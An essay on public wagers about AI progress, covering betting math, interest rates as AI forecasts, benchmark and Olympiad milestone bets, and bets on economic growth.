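Like Greenblatt, Grilo expected AI to automate most software engineering by 2031, though he probably gave near-complete automation a lower chance. He doubted that this automation would lead to explosive economic growth, whereas Greenblatt's median date for growth above 20% a year was around 2035, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI down. A bet on engineers would have missed most of this disagreement, and Grilo asked instead whether Greenblatt expected higher unemployment. The stakes were also a problem, because Greenblatt thought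 $10,000 might be too little to justify writing precise resolution criteria, while $50,000 was a large part of Grilo's savings.

Greenblatt wanted a milestone that would come before it was too late for people to intervene. Grilo pointed out that this shouldn't matter if the money arrived at the start. He was right that Greenblatt could use the $50,000 straight away, but what a dollar is worth after automation still affects whether the bet is a good way to get it. Suppose Greenblatt could instead spend $50,000 of savings that earn 4.5%. That would cost him $63,700 in 2031 *whether or not* AI automates engineers. The bet costs him $75,000, but only if it doesn't. The bet is therefore better when

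75,000 × (1 − p)·v0 < 63,700 × (p·v1 + (1 − p)·v0).

If money is equally valuable whether or not automation happens, Greenblatt needs to give automation a probability above 15%. The threshold rises to 26% if money would be worth half as much after automation, and to 64% if it would be worth a tenth as much. If money would be worth nothing, the probability cancels out and he should always use his savings, as with the extinction bets.

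### Why interest rates depend on AI

Greenblatt took his 4.5% from market interest rates, but those rates should depend partly on how much AI progress people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from a standard formula in economics called the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. The term ρ measures how much people prefer the present, including their chance of dying before they can spend their savings. The term σ measures how strongly they want to keep their spending even over time.

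People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Those who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Explosive growth and a high risk of extinction should therefore both raise real interest rates. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the real rate rises from 3% to 31% if growth rises from 2% to 30%.

That calculation treats the growth as certain. Suppose instead that 30% growth has a 10% chance of starting immediately. With the same preferences, the rate over five and a half years rises only from about 3% to 4.5%, whereas averaging 3% and 31% by their probabilities would give 5.8%. The high-growth outcome counts for less because a dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. After five and a half years of 30% growth, a dollar would be worth about a quarter of what it would be after the same period of 2% growth,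 which is the kind of difference that Kokotajlo and Grilo were arguing about.

Bond prices and betting odds therefore depend on different combinations of p, v1 and v0. The price of a safe bond reflects the average p·v1 + (1 − p)·v0, measured against the value of a dollar today, while a bettor's limiting odds reflect the ratio p·v1/((1 − p)·v0). Knowing both the price and the odds gives only two equations, which is not enough to determine all three quantities.

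Chow and colleagues support the rule with data from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, where higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. They admit that the data points overlap and that they ran no formal tests. Their evidence on mortality comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

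The US 30-year real rate averaged only 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Either investors thought advanced AI was decades away, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates would rise. The three economists considered the first explanation reasonable. They developed the argument in a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

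### Objections to reading bond markets as forecasts

Yudkowsky argued that the market can't forecast extinction. A trader who spots a coming event usually profits when everyone else notices it too, which never happens if AI kills everyone first. A trader who sold long-term bonds in 2023 would make money only if most other investors also became convinced they would soon die, early enough for her to collect a bonus and spend it. He therefore thought low interest rates showed only that investors didn't expect this change of mind.

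One reply to Yudkowsky's objection was that growth and visible dangers might both increase for some years before a catastrophe, so rates would rise while traders were still alive to benefit. The objection is convincing for a sudden catastrophe, but it does much less to explain why investors would ignore a long economic boom.

Not everyone accepts that faster growth raises interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones, people in a richer future might still have good uses for an extra dollar, and so a reason to save now. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) mentions models with a growing variety of goods among those in which faster growth need not raise rates.

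Two models by Maresca point in opposite directions on interest rates. Maresca (2025) found that beliefs about AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. In the second model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% but the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, so those who rely on safe bonds may expect to become poorer and save more.

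Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that rich investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everyone. Growth of 11% with very unequal gains is easier to imagine, so their reply is weaker against Maresca's scenario.

### How yields have responded to AI news

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields (the returns that bonds offer buyers) around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI simply raised expected growth.

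The researchers then divided the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around them. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the date moved earlier, and the changes around the others were not statistically significant.

The evidence is stronger for an immediate reaction than for a lasting one. For the 17 "good news" releases, the fall within 15 trading days was statistically significant in both main tests, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once. The fall over 30 days was significant in a test that compared the releases with random dates in the same years, but not in a stricter test that shifted the bond data in time. More than half of the releases were in 2025, so many of these periods overlap. Removing certain sets of two or three dates also makes the result insignificant.

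A drop in investors' worry about extinction probably doesn't fully explain the study's results. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be useless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should leave the ratio of their prices the same, but the ratio changed for long-term bonds. In the simplest model, each release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to implausibly large totals, which is a reason to look for another explanation.

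Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that good news about AI lowers Treasury yields because investors expect more growth. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, which makes the government's debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. But as Andrews and Farboodi point out, the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the AI releases. It probably should have moved if lenders felt much safer.

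Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. So investors seem to respond to AI news, but nobody can yet tell from the direction of the response whether they expect growth, inequality or something else.

Meanwhile, interest rates have risen generally. Robertson, a Reuters journalist, reported in August 2026 that 30-year real yields in the United States were near an 18-year high of about 3%. Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026) noted that long-run inflation expectations had barely moved while yields rose, so inflation doesn't explain the increase.

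AI is partly responsible for higher interest rates, though not necessarily because investors expect superintelligence. Technology companies had borrowed $250 billion worldwide by early June, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), and governments were selling more bonds too. Competition for the same savings pushes rates up. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) finds that investment in data centres has this effect, but that a fall in housing investment was offsetting it for the time being.

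Under the preferences that Chow and colleagues assumed, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate of 3% for ordinary growth of 2%. The rise in real rates since 2022 has brought them up to the level Chow and colleagues would expect without any acceleration from AI. In a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

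Someone who followed the advice to bet on rising rates would still have done well. A 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at maturity would have lost about a quarter of its real price as yields rose from 1.6% to 3% between the end of 2022 and August 2026. A trader who bet against the bond could have made that profit without being right about AI.

### Agreeing on a rate

Grilo and Greenblatt could have avoided choosing between 4.5% and 10% by using bruce's idea of promising index-fund shares instead of cash. Grilo could have given Greenblatt $50,000 worth of shares, and Greenblatt could have promised to return 1.2 times as many if AI fell short. If shares did equally well in both outcomes, Grilo would break even at a 1 in 6 chance of automation.

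But shares might do much better if AI automates engineers, and that is the outcome in which Grilo gets nothing back. If they would then be worth m times as much as they would be otherwise, his break-even chance of automation is

0.2/(0.2 + m).

It falls from 17% when m is 1 to 9% when m is 2 and 6% when m is 3. Grilo and Greenblatt would no longer need to agree on the average return from stocks, but they would need to agree on how much automation would raise it.

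## Bets on benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, 2021 to 2025

Forecasters who can't agree on terms for superintelligence or automated engineers can bet on published test scores instead. Anyone can check a score, but it is a proxy milestone, useful only if it tracks what the bettors disagree about. Two well-known bets of this kind date from early 2022. One covered seven milestones and the other covered a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the people who expected slower progress lost both.

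### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a LessWrong user put the chance that AI was three to seven years from being extremely dangerous at more than 30%, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study the pace of AI progress, thought this was strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these things would happen:

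- An AI system scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with $1 billion worth of computing at cloud prices.
- A system scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A system solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
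- A system wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot loads a dishwasher and puts the dishes away, without breaking any and in less than 1.2 times the time a person needs.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and odds of 3 to 1 for 1 January 2030, with the person taking the bet risking $3 for every $1 they could win. That person would expect to break even if they thought there was a 50% chance of two or more milestones being met by the 2026 deadline, or a 75% chance by the 2030 deadline.

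Two forum users took up the whole $1,000. Tomás B. accepted the 2026 version at $500 a side, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose to Helm-Burger, but he could still expect to profit because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

The offer was capped, and two people were enough to reach the cap. At least two others had said they wanted to bet. A reader later found it suspicious that so few people had accepted when dozens or even hundreds on the forum claimed to expect AGI soon, but the cap had limited how many could.

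### Why the list was weak

Seven milestones look like a lot, but any two of them were enough to lose the bet. If each has the same probability x of arriving in time, and they are independent, the chance that no more than one arrives is

(1 − x)^7 + 7x(1 − x)^6.

If the seven milestones are independent and equally likely, Barnett and Besiroglu have a 50% chance of winning when each milestone has about a 23% chance of being met, and a 25% chance when each has about 34%. If one milestone is certain, they win only if the other six all fail, and the 2026 bet is then even when each of those has an 11% chance rather than 23%.

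Correlation works in their favour, because general progress in AI tends to drive several milestones at once. In the extreme case where all seven arrive together or not at all, the 2026 bet is even only if the chance of all seven arriving is 50%. They could therefore have underestimated some milestones and still had a good bet, but Barnett came to think they had misjudged nearly every item.

Barnett's doubts began with MATH. In June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored above 50% on it, and he downloaded the problems to read them. Many were routine exercises. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model, so the low score was poor evidence that the problems were hard. He lowered his estimate of his chances of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, which were exactly his break-even points.

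In a later retrospective, he went through the whole list.

| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| Large training run | Computing for the largest models was doubling every six months, which would easily meet the condition in time |
| MATH | About 80% of the problems need no sophisticated insight |
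| APPS | A program could pass all the tests without being correct |
| Olympiad gold | Other people may have exaggerated how hard it is |
| Dishwashing robot | The prediction was probably right |
| Tesla | 100,000 miles isn't very far, since most drivers cover more in a lifetime |

He may have been too hard on himself about Tesla. The bet counts a gross traffic violation as a major mistake, and one reader doubted that most people could drive 100,000 miles without a risky blunder.

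Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both paid. Barnett didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and he thought that if he won it would probably be on a technicality. He also didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Readers were already citing GPT-4's average score on MMLU, although the MMLU condition applies to every subject, and a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, although the spending condition concerns the cost of one training run. One of the winners took the money but reserved the right to reverse the payment if progress turned out to be slower.

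AI systems had probably met at least two of the conditions by January 2026. In May 2024, Google reported that a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics had scored just over 91% on MATH without tools. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The MATH result is easier to dispute, because the rules exclude models that have trained on the test questions. Researchers had found that models did worse on MATH problems with changed numbers, possibly because they had memorised the originals. But one commenter on the bet pointed out that new numbers can also make a problem harder.

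The other conditions are harder to check. GPT-4 averaged 86% on MMLU but could still have scored below 80% in some subjects. AI companies rarely disclose what they spend on a training run. For the driving condition, Tesla would have to publish an error rate that includes the mistakes its drivers prevented by taking over. So a company could reach some of these milestones without publishing the evidence needed to settle the bet. If the MATH score counts, though, Tomás B. would have won in July 2025, more than two years after Barnett paid.

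### Did the odds contradict the original claim?

Several readers objected that a person could agree with the original post and still refuse the bet. The post gave short timelines a probability of just over 30%, but the 2030 version of the bet required 75% confidence. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave imminent AGI a 30% chance should think it much more likely that two of the milestones would be met.

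How much higher depends on what that person expects if timelines are long. Let s be the probability of short timelines. Suppose that two milestones are certain to arrive in time if timelines are short, and have a probability b of doing so otherwise. The overall chance of two milestones is

s + (1 − s)b.

With s at 30%, this reaches 75% only if b is at least 64%. So someone who believed the post but thought two milestones had a 60% chance even under slower progress could sensibly turn down the 2030 bet.

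The 2026 version is a better test because it requires b to be only 29%, but it is still imperfect. The post's window ran until 2029, so two milestones might come too late for the bet even if timelines were short. The post's author also imagined an AI that was extremely good at writing software but not much better than existing systems at understanding the physical world. In that scenario, he thought only MMLU and APPS were likely, although the two mathematics milestones seemed plausible. He nevertheless appears to have offered to take the 2026 bet at even odds. He had also retracted the post, saying it wasn't constructive.

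After Barnett conceded, another reader argued that he should now accept the post's claim. But losing the bet is weaker evidence for short timelines than winning it would have been against them. On the same assumptions, the probability of short timelines after two milestones arrive is

s/(s + (1 − s)b).

Let b be the probability that at least two milestones arrive by the deadline if timelines are not short. For someone who starts with a 30% probability of short timelines, seeing at least two arrive raises it to 40% if b is 64%, or to about 60% if b is 29%. Neither result comes close to confirming short timelines. If no more than one milestone had arrived, the probability would have fallen to zero, refuting them.

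Other readers thought the offer implied that Barnett and Besiroglu had short timelines themselves, since they gave impressive achievements a substantial chance within four to eight years. Barnett answered that there is a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. He argued that AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012, and that each time researchers came up with a harder one. He and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks because they were fairly neutral. People who expected AI to take off suddenly and people who expected gradual change could both expect high scores to come first.

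Barnett later forecast a gap of more than two decades between AI that scores very highly on college exams and AI that radically transforms the human condition, partly because regulation or war might cause delays. Over two years, his median date for the exam scores moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for the transformation moved from about 2070 to 2047. That 23-year change is large for someone who thought benchmarks were weak evidence about transformation. He probably had other reasons for it as well, so it is hard to say how much of it came from the milestones.

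### A 33% return over eight years

Another reader complained that anyone who took the 2030 version would lock up their money for almost eight years to earn 33%. That comes to

(4/3)^(1/7.7) − 1 = 3.8%

a year, even if they were certain of winning, and an index fund would probably do better. The complaint would be decisive if a third party held the stakes. With investments returning 5% elsewhere, Helm-Burger would have needed to be 109% sure of winning.

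But nobody held the stakes, so Helm-Burger could keep his $1,500 invested, and his threshold stayed at 75%. If he won, the $500 would add to what his investments earned.

The same reader argued that money is worth nothing to the dead, as other pessimists had said about bets on extinction. When someone suggested that Barnett and Besiroglu should pay Helm-Burger in advance, he replied that he was betting on frightening progress towards an explosion in AI capabilities by the deadline, not on the explosion itself. The sum was too small to change how he lived, and he mainly wanted to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously. So his acceptance is evidence of his wish to be seen betting as well as of his forecast.

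### Settling a long bet early

Barnett and Besiroglu also offered to divide the wait into a series of two-year contracts. Besiroglu had described the procedure two weeks before in *Tamay's Shortform* (Tamay, 2022), a page of short posts. It is meant for people who disagree about a distant event but can't find a relevant near-term event to bet on.

The bettors agree on odds and a review date. At the review, each sends their current probability to a trusted intermediary, who announces both numbers at the same time. The bettors can then end the bet with a payment that depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds. To discourage lying, each must also accept a further bet at odds based on the probability they reported, and the other bettor may choose either side. If they don't settle, they repeat the process at the next review.

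Besiroglu left the exact formula open, but a simple version could work as follows. A sceptic sells a believer a ticket that pays $1,000 if the event happens. They agree on a price of $400, which corresponds to a probability of 40%, and neither hands over any money yet. Two years later the believer reports 70% and the sceptic reports 40%. The average is 55%, so the ticket is now worth $550 and the sceptic pays the believer the $150 difference.

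Suppose the believer reports 90% when she thinks 70%. The average rises to 65% and she receives another $100. But the sceptic can make her buy a second ticket at 90% of its face value, when she thinks it is worth 70%. If this ticket also pays $1,000, she expects to lose $200 on it. If it pays $500, she expects to lose $100, which cancels what she gained by exaggerating. The follow-up bet must therefore be at least half the size of the original.

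The follow-up bet must be even larger if her loss would come later. With six years left until the event and interest at 5%, it would have to be about two-thirds the size of the original, because she gets the $100 immediately. Two people who wanted to avoid a long bet could therefore end up in another one. The procedure works best when their views have converged enough that neither wants the follow-up bet.

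A forum user called Dagon doubted that the bettors' views would converge before any event tested them if each already thought the other was weighing the evidence badly. Dagon recommended looking for the reasons behind the disagreement and betting on shorter-term events that the bettors would predict differently for those reasons. That is good advice where such events exist, but Besiroglu had designed the procedure for people who had already looked for them and found none.

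Another user, MichaelStJules, pointed out that money could change hands even if neither bettor had changed their mind. Suppose the believer thought 80% and the sceptic thought 30% from the start, but they agreed on a price of 40%. The average of their honest reports is 55%, so the believer collects $150 at the first review without any news. Besiroglu replied that a bettor who gets favourable odds always expects to gain more. MichaelStJules accepted this, but thought the payments would still be a poor guide to how opinion was moving. One remedy would be to collect sealed reports at the beginning too, and use their average as the starting price. Nobody would then have to pay if nobody's opinion changed.

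MichaelStJules also suggested a market where people could sell their positions early, or a bet on how Metaculus's forecast would change. Either would involve more people than the two original bettors, which would make it harder for one bettor to move the price by exaggerating. Kokotajlo later asked whether outsiders could demand follow-up bets under Besiroglu's procedure. Besiroglu said he had only the original opponent in mind, since having to trade with everybody would be quite a commitment.

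The 2022 bets ended early without any of these rules, because Barnett and Besiroglu changed their minds so much that they simply paid.

### Olympiad gold by 2025

Barnett and Besiroglu took their Olympiad criteria from another public bet. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a disagreement between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They staked what Christiano called epistemic credit rather than money.

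The bet came out of a long argument in November 2021 about whether AI progress would be smooth enough to predict. Christiano thought very surprising things happened rarely, and wanted Yudkowsky to make forecasts they could compare. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if an AI won gold at the Olympiad in 2024. Christiano initially gave that about a 1% chance, and soon gave less than a 4% chance of it happening by the end of 2025.

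Christiano then looked through ten past Olympiads. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, and he found that four correct solutions were enough for gold more often than he remembered. He could imagine a machine winning gold in two of the ten years, and thought it would be tough but possible in another four. An AI would also get several attempts, so one easy year could be enough. He raised his forecast to 8%, roughly Metaculus's forecast at the time, and kept 4% for a separate prediction that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

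The criteria started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Christiano and Yudkowsky dropped its requirement that the program be open source, since neither wanted to forecast whether a company would publish its code. Christiano gave more detail in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on Manifold that paid out if either man acknowledged a success:

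- The AI had to solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check.
- It had four and a half hours for each day's three problems, the same as a human contestant.
- The company had to choose its software and hardware before the contest. It couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
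- Christiano would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible.

The deadline remained slightly ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", which might include a system finished in the autumn and tested on that summer's problems. Christiano's forecast was for systems built before the contest, and he said he would have given the looser version about 10%. If a capable system had appeared in October, both men could reasonably have claimed to have won.

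Google DeepMind had come close in 2024. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, recall that its systems solved four problems that year and scored 28 points, enough for silver. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems took two to three days, so they would also have exceeded the time limit.

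On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same time limits as people, without tools or internet access. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini. That model also worked in ordinary language and finished within the time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers.

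Both systems scored just enough for gold, so solving one problem fewer would have cost them the medal.

The coordinators confirmed that Gemini's answers were correct, but they didn't check the model or how the company had used it. So there was only the companies' word that they had followed the rules about building the system in advance and making only one attempt. Christiano had said he would give companies the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week of the contest and there was no clear sign that they had adjusted the system after a failure. A commenter on his post later reported that the market had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour and that Christiano had confirmed this.

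Christiano wasn't unusually pessimistic about AI and mathematics. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes Wei as recalling that in 2021 he predicted AI would score only 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### What the medal measured

A gold medal is a noisy measure of mathematical ability, because the problems change every year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the 2025 contest happened to be a poor test. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. He rated the five problems that the systems solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. An Olympiad normally has two hard problems, and only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

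AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Gemini had solved one rated 30 from the 2025 American olympiad, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. No system could solve the sixth problem in 2025, which was much harder than anything AI had solved before. The contest therefore had no problem of the right difficulty to reveal a new ability. Epoch AI saw progress in reliability, because each company submitted one set of answers and all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

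Christiano had expected this kind of noise. In 2022 he wrote that with four attempts, the chance of gold would mostly depend on getting an easy year. He therefore made the separate forecast about the hardest problem, usually the sixth. He was right about that forecast, since neither system solved the problem in 2025 and the 2024 systems had taken days. But he admitted that his rule for choosing the hardest problem was noisy too. Some problems that stump people can be solved by lengthy calculation, which a machine can do easily.

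He had also expected that a traditional theorem-proving program might win gold if the problems happened to suit it, and thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. The winning systems were language models, but the one problem they couldn't solve was in combinatorics. He was therefore more accurate about which problems would be hard for machines than about the probability of a medal.

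### How much one outcome says

The likelihood ratio measures how far a result favours one forecaster over another. It is the probability that one of them gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave. For the gold medal it is

0.16/0.08 = 2

in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, it would have been

0.92/0.84 = 1.10

in Christiano's. An observer who trusted the two men equally beforehand, and who judged them only on this bet, should give Yudkowsky 67% of their trust after the medal. If there had been no medal, Christiano would have got just 52%.

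Christiano counts the credit in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the ratio. Yudkowsky earned one bit, whereas Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit for a correct "no". This difference is fair because both men thought failure was likely, so a failure would hardly have distinguished their forecasts.

To judge such a bet before it is settled, one can take the average of the possible results in bits, weighted by their probabilities. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, he could expect to gain

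0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits.

He would need about 20 independent bets like this one before he could expect to be ahead by a factor of two. The table compares this bet with other pairs of forecasts.

| The two forecasts | Ratio if the event happens | Ratio if it doesn't | Bits the higher forecaster expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 16% | 2 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| 4% and 16% | 4 | 1.14 | 0.16 |
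| 30% and 60% | 2 | 1.75 | 0.28 |
| 10% and 90% | 9 | 9 | 2.5 |

Christiano looked up past Olympiads and raised his forecast from 4% to 8%, which halved the ratio by which the medal would count against him. Yudkowsky's forecast of "at least 16%" doesn't determine how much credit he should get. If he had said 30%, the medal would have favoured him by a factor of 3.75, but failure would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 1.31. Christiano invited him to name a higher number in advance, so that he would take on the extra risk along with the extra credit. Yudkowsky apparently didn't, and Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

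Christiano had first written that if he and Yudkowsky had started with equal weight, Yudkowsky should get twice as much weight as him after a gold medal. One reader thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote. The ratio compares two numbers that the men produced after a few hours' thought, and either number could be a poor summary of its author's wider view of AI. Observers also had other evidence about both men, some of which overlapped with what they could learn from this bet.

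In 2022, Christiano wrote that if an AI won a gold medal, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. He expected to learn much less about whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to follow. Writing this down beforehand made it harder for him to dismiss the result afterwards, which the odds alone don't do.

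A cash bet would have been awkward. If a ticket had cost 12 cents per dollar of payout, halfway between their forecasts, each man would have expected to gain only $4 on a $100 pot. With the stakes locked up for nearly three and a half years and investments returning 5%, their forecasts would have had to be about 18 points apart for any odds to suit them both, but they were only 8 points apart.

A larger set of bets would have given observers more evidence. Christiano had suggested this in 2021, using forecasts of 4% and 12%. If eight independent events with those forecasts all failed to happen, the results would favour the person who forecast 4% by a factor of two. If exactly one happened, they would favour the person who forecast 12% by a factor of about 1.6. But the two struggled to find even a second clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky named several events that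 he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but he noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, in which case he would collect only just before it did.

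## Bets on growth, unemployment and an AI market crash

Barnett argued in 2022 that AI could keep beating benchmarks for years without transforming the economy. Forecasters who want to bet on the transformation itself can use economic statistics, which governments publish whether or not AI companies disclose anything. But wars, recessions and retirements also affect these statistics, so someone can win such a bet for reasons unrelated to AI.

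The table describes four of these bets from the side of whoever expects the more dramatic outcome.

| Bettors | What has to happen | Deadline | Stake and prize | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half | End of 2044 | $5,000 for $1,000 | 17% |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person rises 15% above an earlier peak | End of 2033 | $240,000 for $60,000 | 20% |
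| Manheim against Grilo | US unemployment averages more than 8% | End of 2027 | $2,000 for $1,000 | 33% |
| Ellen against Abramovitch | Revenue collapses at two of three AI companies | End of 2026 | $25,000 for $5,000 | 17% |

### Four times the output, or half

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. In their bet, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output, after inflation, is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it in any year through 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with consumer prices.

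Karnofsky breaks even if the combined probability of a boom or a collapse is 1,000/6,000, or 1/6. He could accept the bet if he gave a boom a 17% chance and a collapse none, or the other way round. Output must grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, it would rise by about 80%. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

Karnofsky could also collect long before Caplan can. Payment is due within three months of a clear result, but Caplan can't win until 2044 is over. If Karnofsky expects any win to come ten years before then and can earn 5% a year after inflation, his $5,000 would grow to about $8,100 by the time Caplan could have won. That lowers Karnofsky's break-even probability from 17% to 11%.

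Caplan judges the bet, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output crossed either threshold "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as things that autonomous AI systems build in space and no human buys. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, which favours Karnofsky, but Caplan has $5,000 to lose. His reputation for honest betting is probably worth more to him than that, so he is unlikely to deny an obvious boom. A borderline case would be harder to judge, such as one reader's example of output reaching 3.99 times its 2024 level.

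If either man dies or becomes incapacitated first, no money changes hands, but a backup judge still names a winner. Caplan chose the backups, starting with the economist Alex Tabarrok.

### A 15% rise in one year

On 14 August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on explosive growth in a post on X, and he and four others agreed the terms over the next two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists three separate bets at 4 to 1. Moll risks $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Andrew Ho risks $100,000 against $25,000 from Samuel Albanie, and has a separate bet with Tom Cohen for the same stakes.

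MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to and including the last quarter of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier. With an ordinary year-on-year comparison, his side could win because of a recovery from recession. If output per person fell from 100 to 88 and rose to 102 a year later, it would have grown by 16% in that year but be only 2% above its old peak.

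If the economy never shrinks, the earlier peak is the figure from a year before, so growth has to reach 15% within a single year. MacAskill's side would win if growth hit 15% for one year and then went back to 2%, but would lose if it ran at 14% a year until the end of 2033, even though Americans would then be about two and a half times as rich. In Karnofsky's bet, a short burst of growth isn't enough, but 20 years at 7.5%, half of Moll's threshold, would be.

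People can doubt that growth will reach 15% without being sceptical about AI. When asked to imagine AI overtaking people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts forecast US growth of only around 4% a year. The bet is therefore largely about how very capable AI would affect an economy.

Caplan and Barnett had set out this disagreement in 2023, when they bet on whether world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. *Explosive Growth Bet* quotes Barnett's argument that factories can produce computing hardware much faster than people can raise children, and that software is very cheap to copy. AI workers could therefore multiply very quickly and improve the technology as they did. Caplan replies that shortages of resources, poor distribution and above all politics will get in the way. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when building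 permits can take a decade. But Barnett needs growth of only 30%, so the example overstates his forecast.

Moll and his opponents rely on official figures and have tried to anticipate how AI might distort them. If statisticians start counting AI systems as part of the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans. If growth is first reported as between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. A neutral arbiter, not yet chosen, will settle disputes. These rules leave less room for argument than Caplan's judgment does, but MacAskill has no one to appeal to if AI provides valuable free services that the official figures miss.

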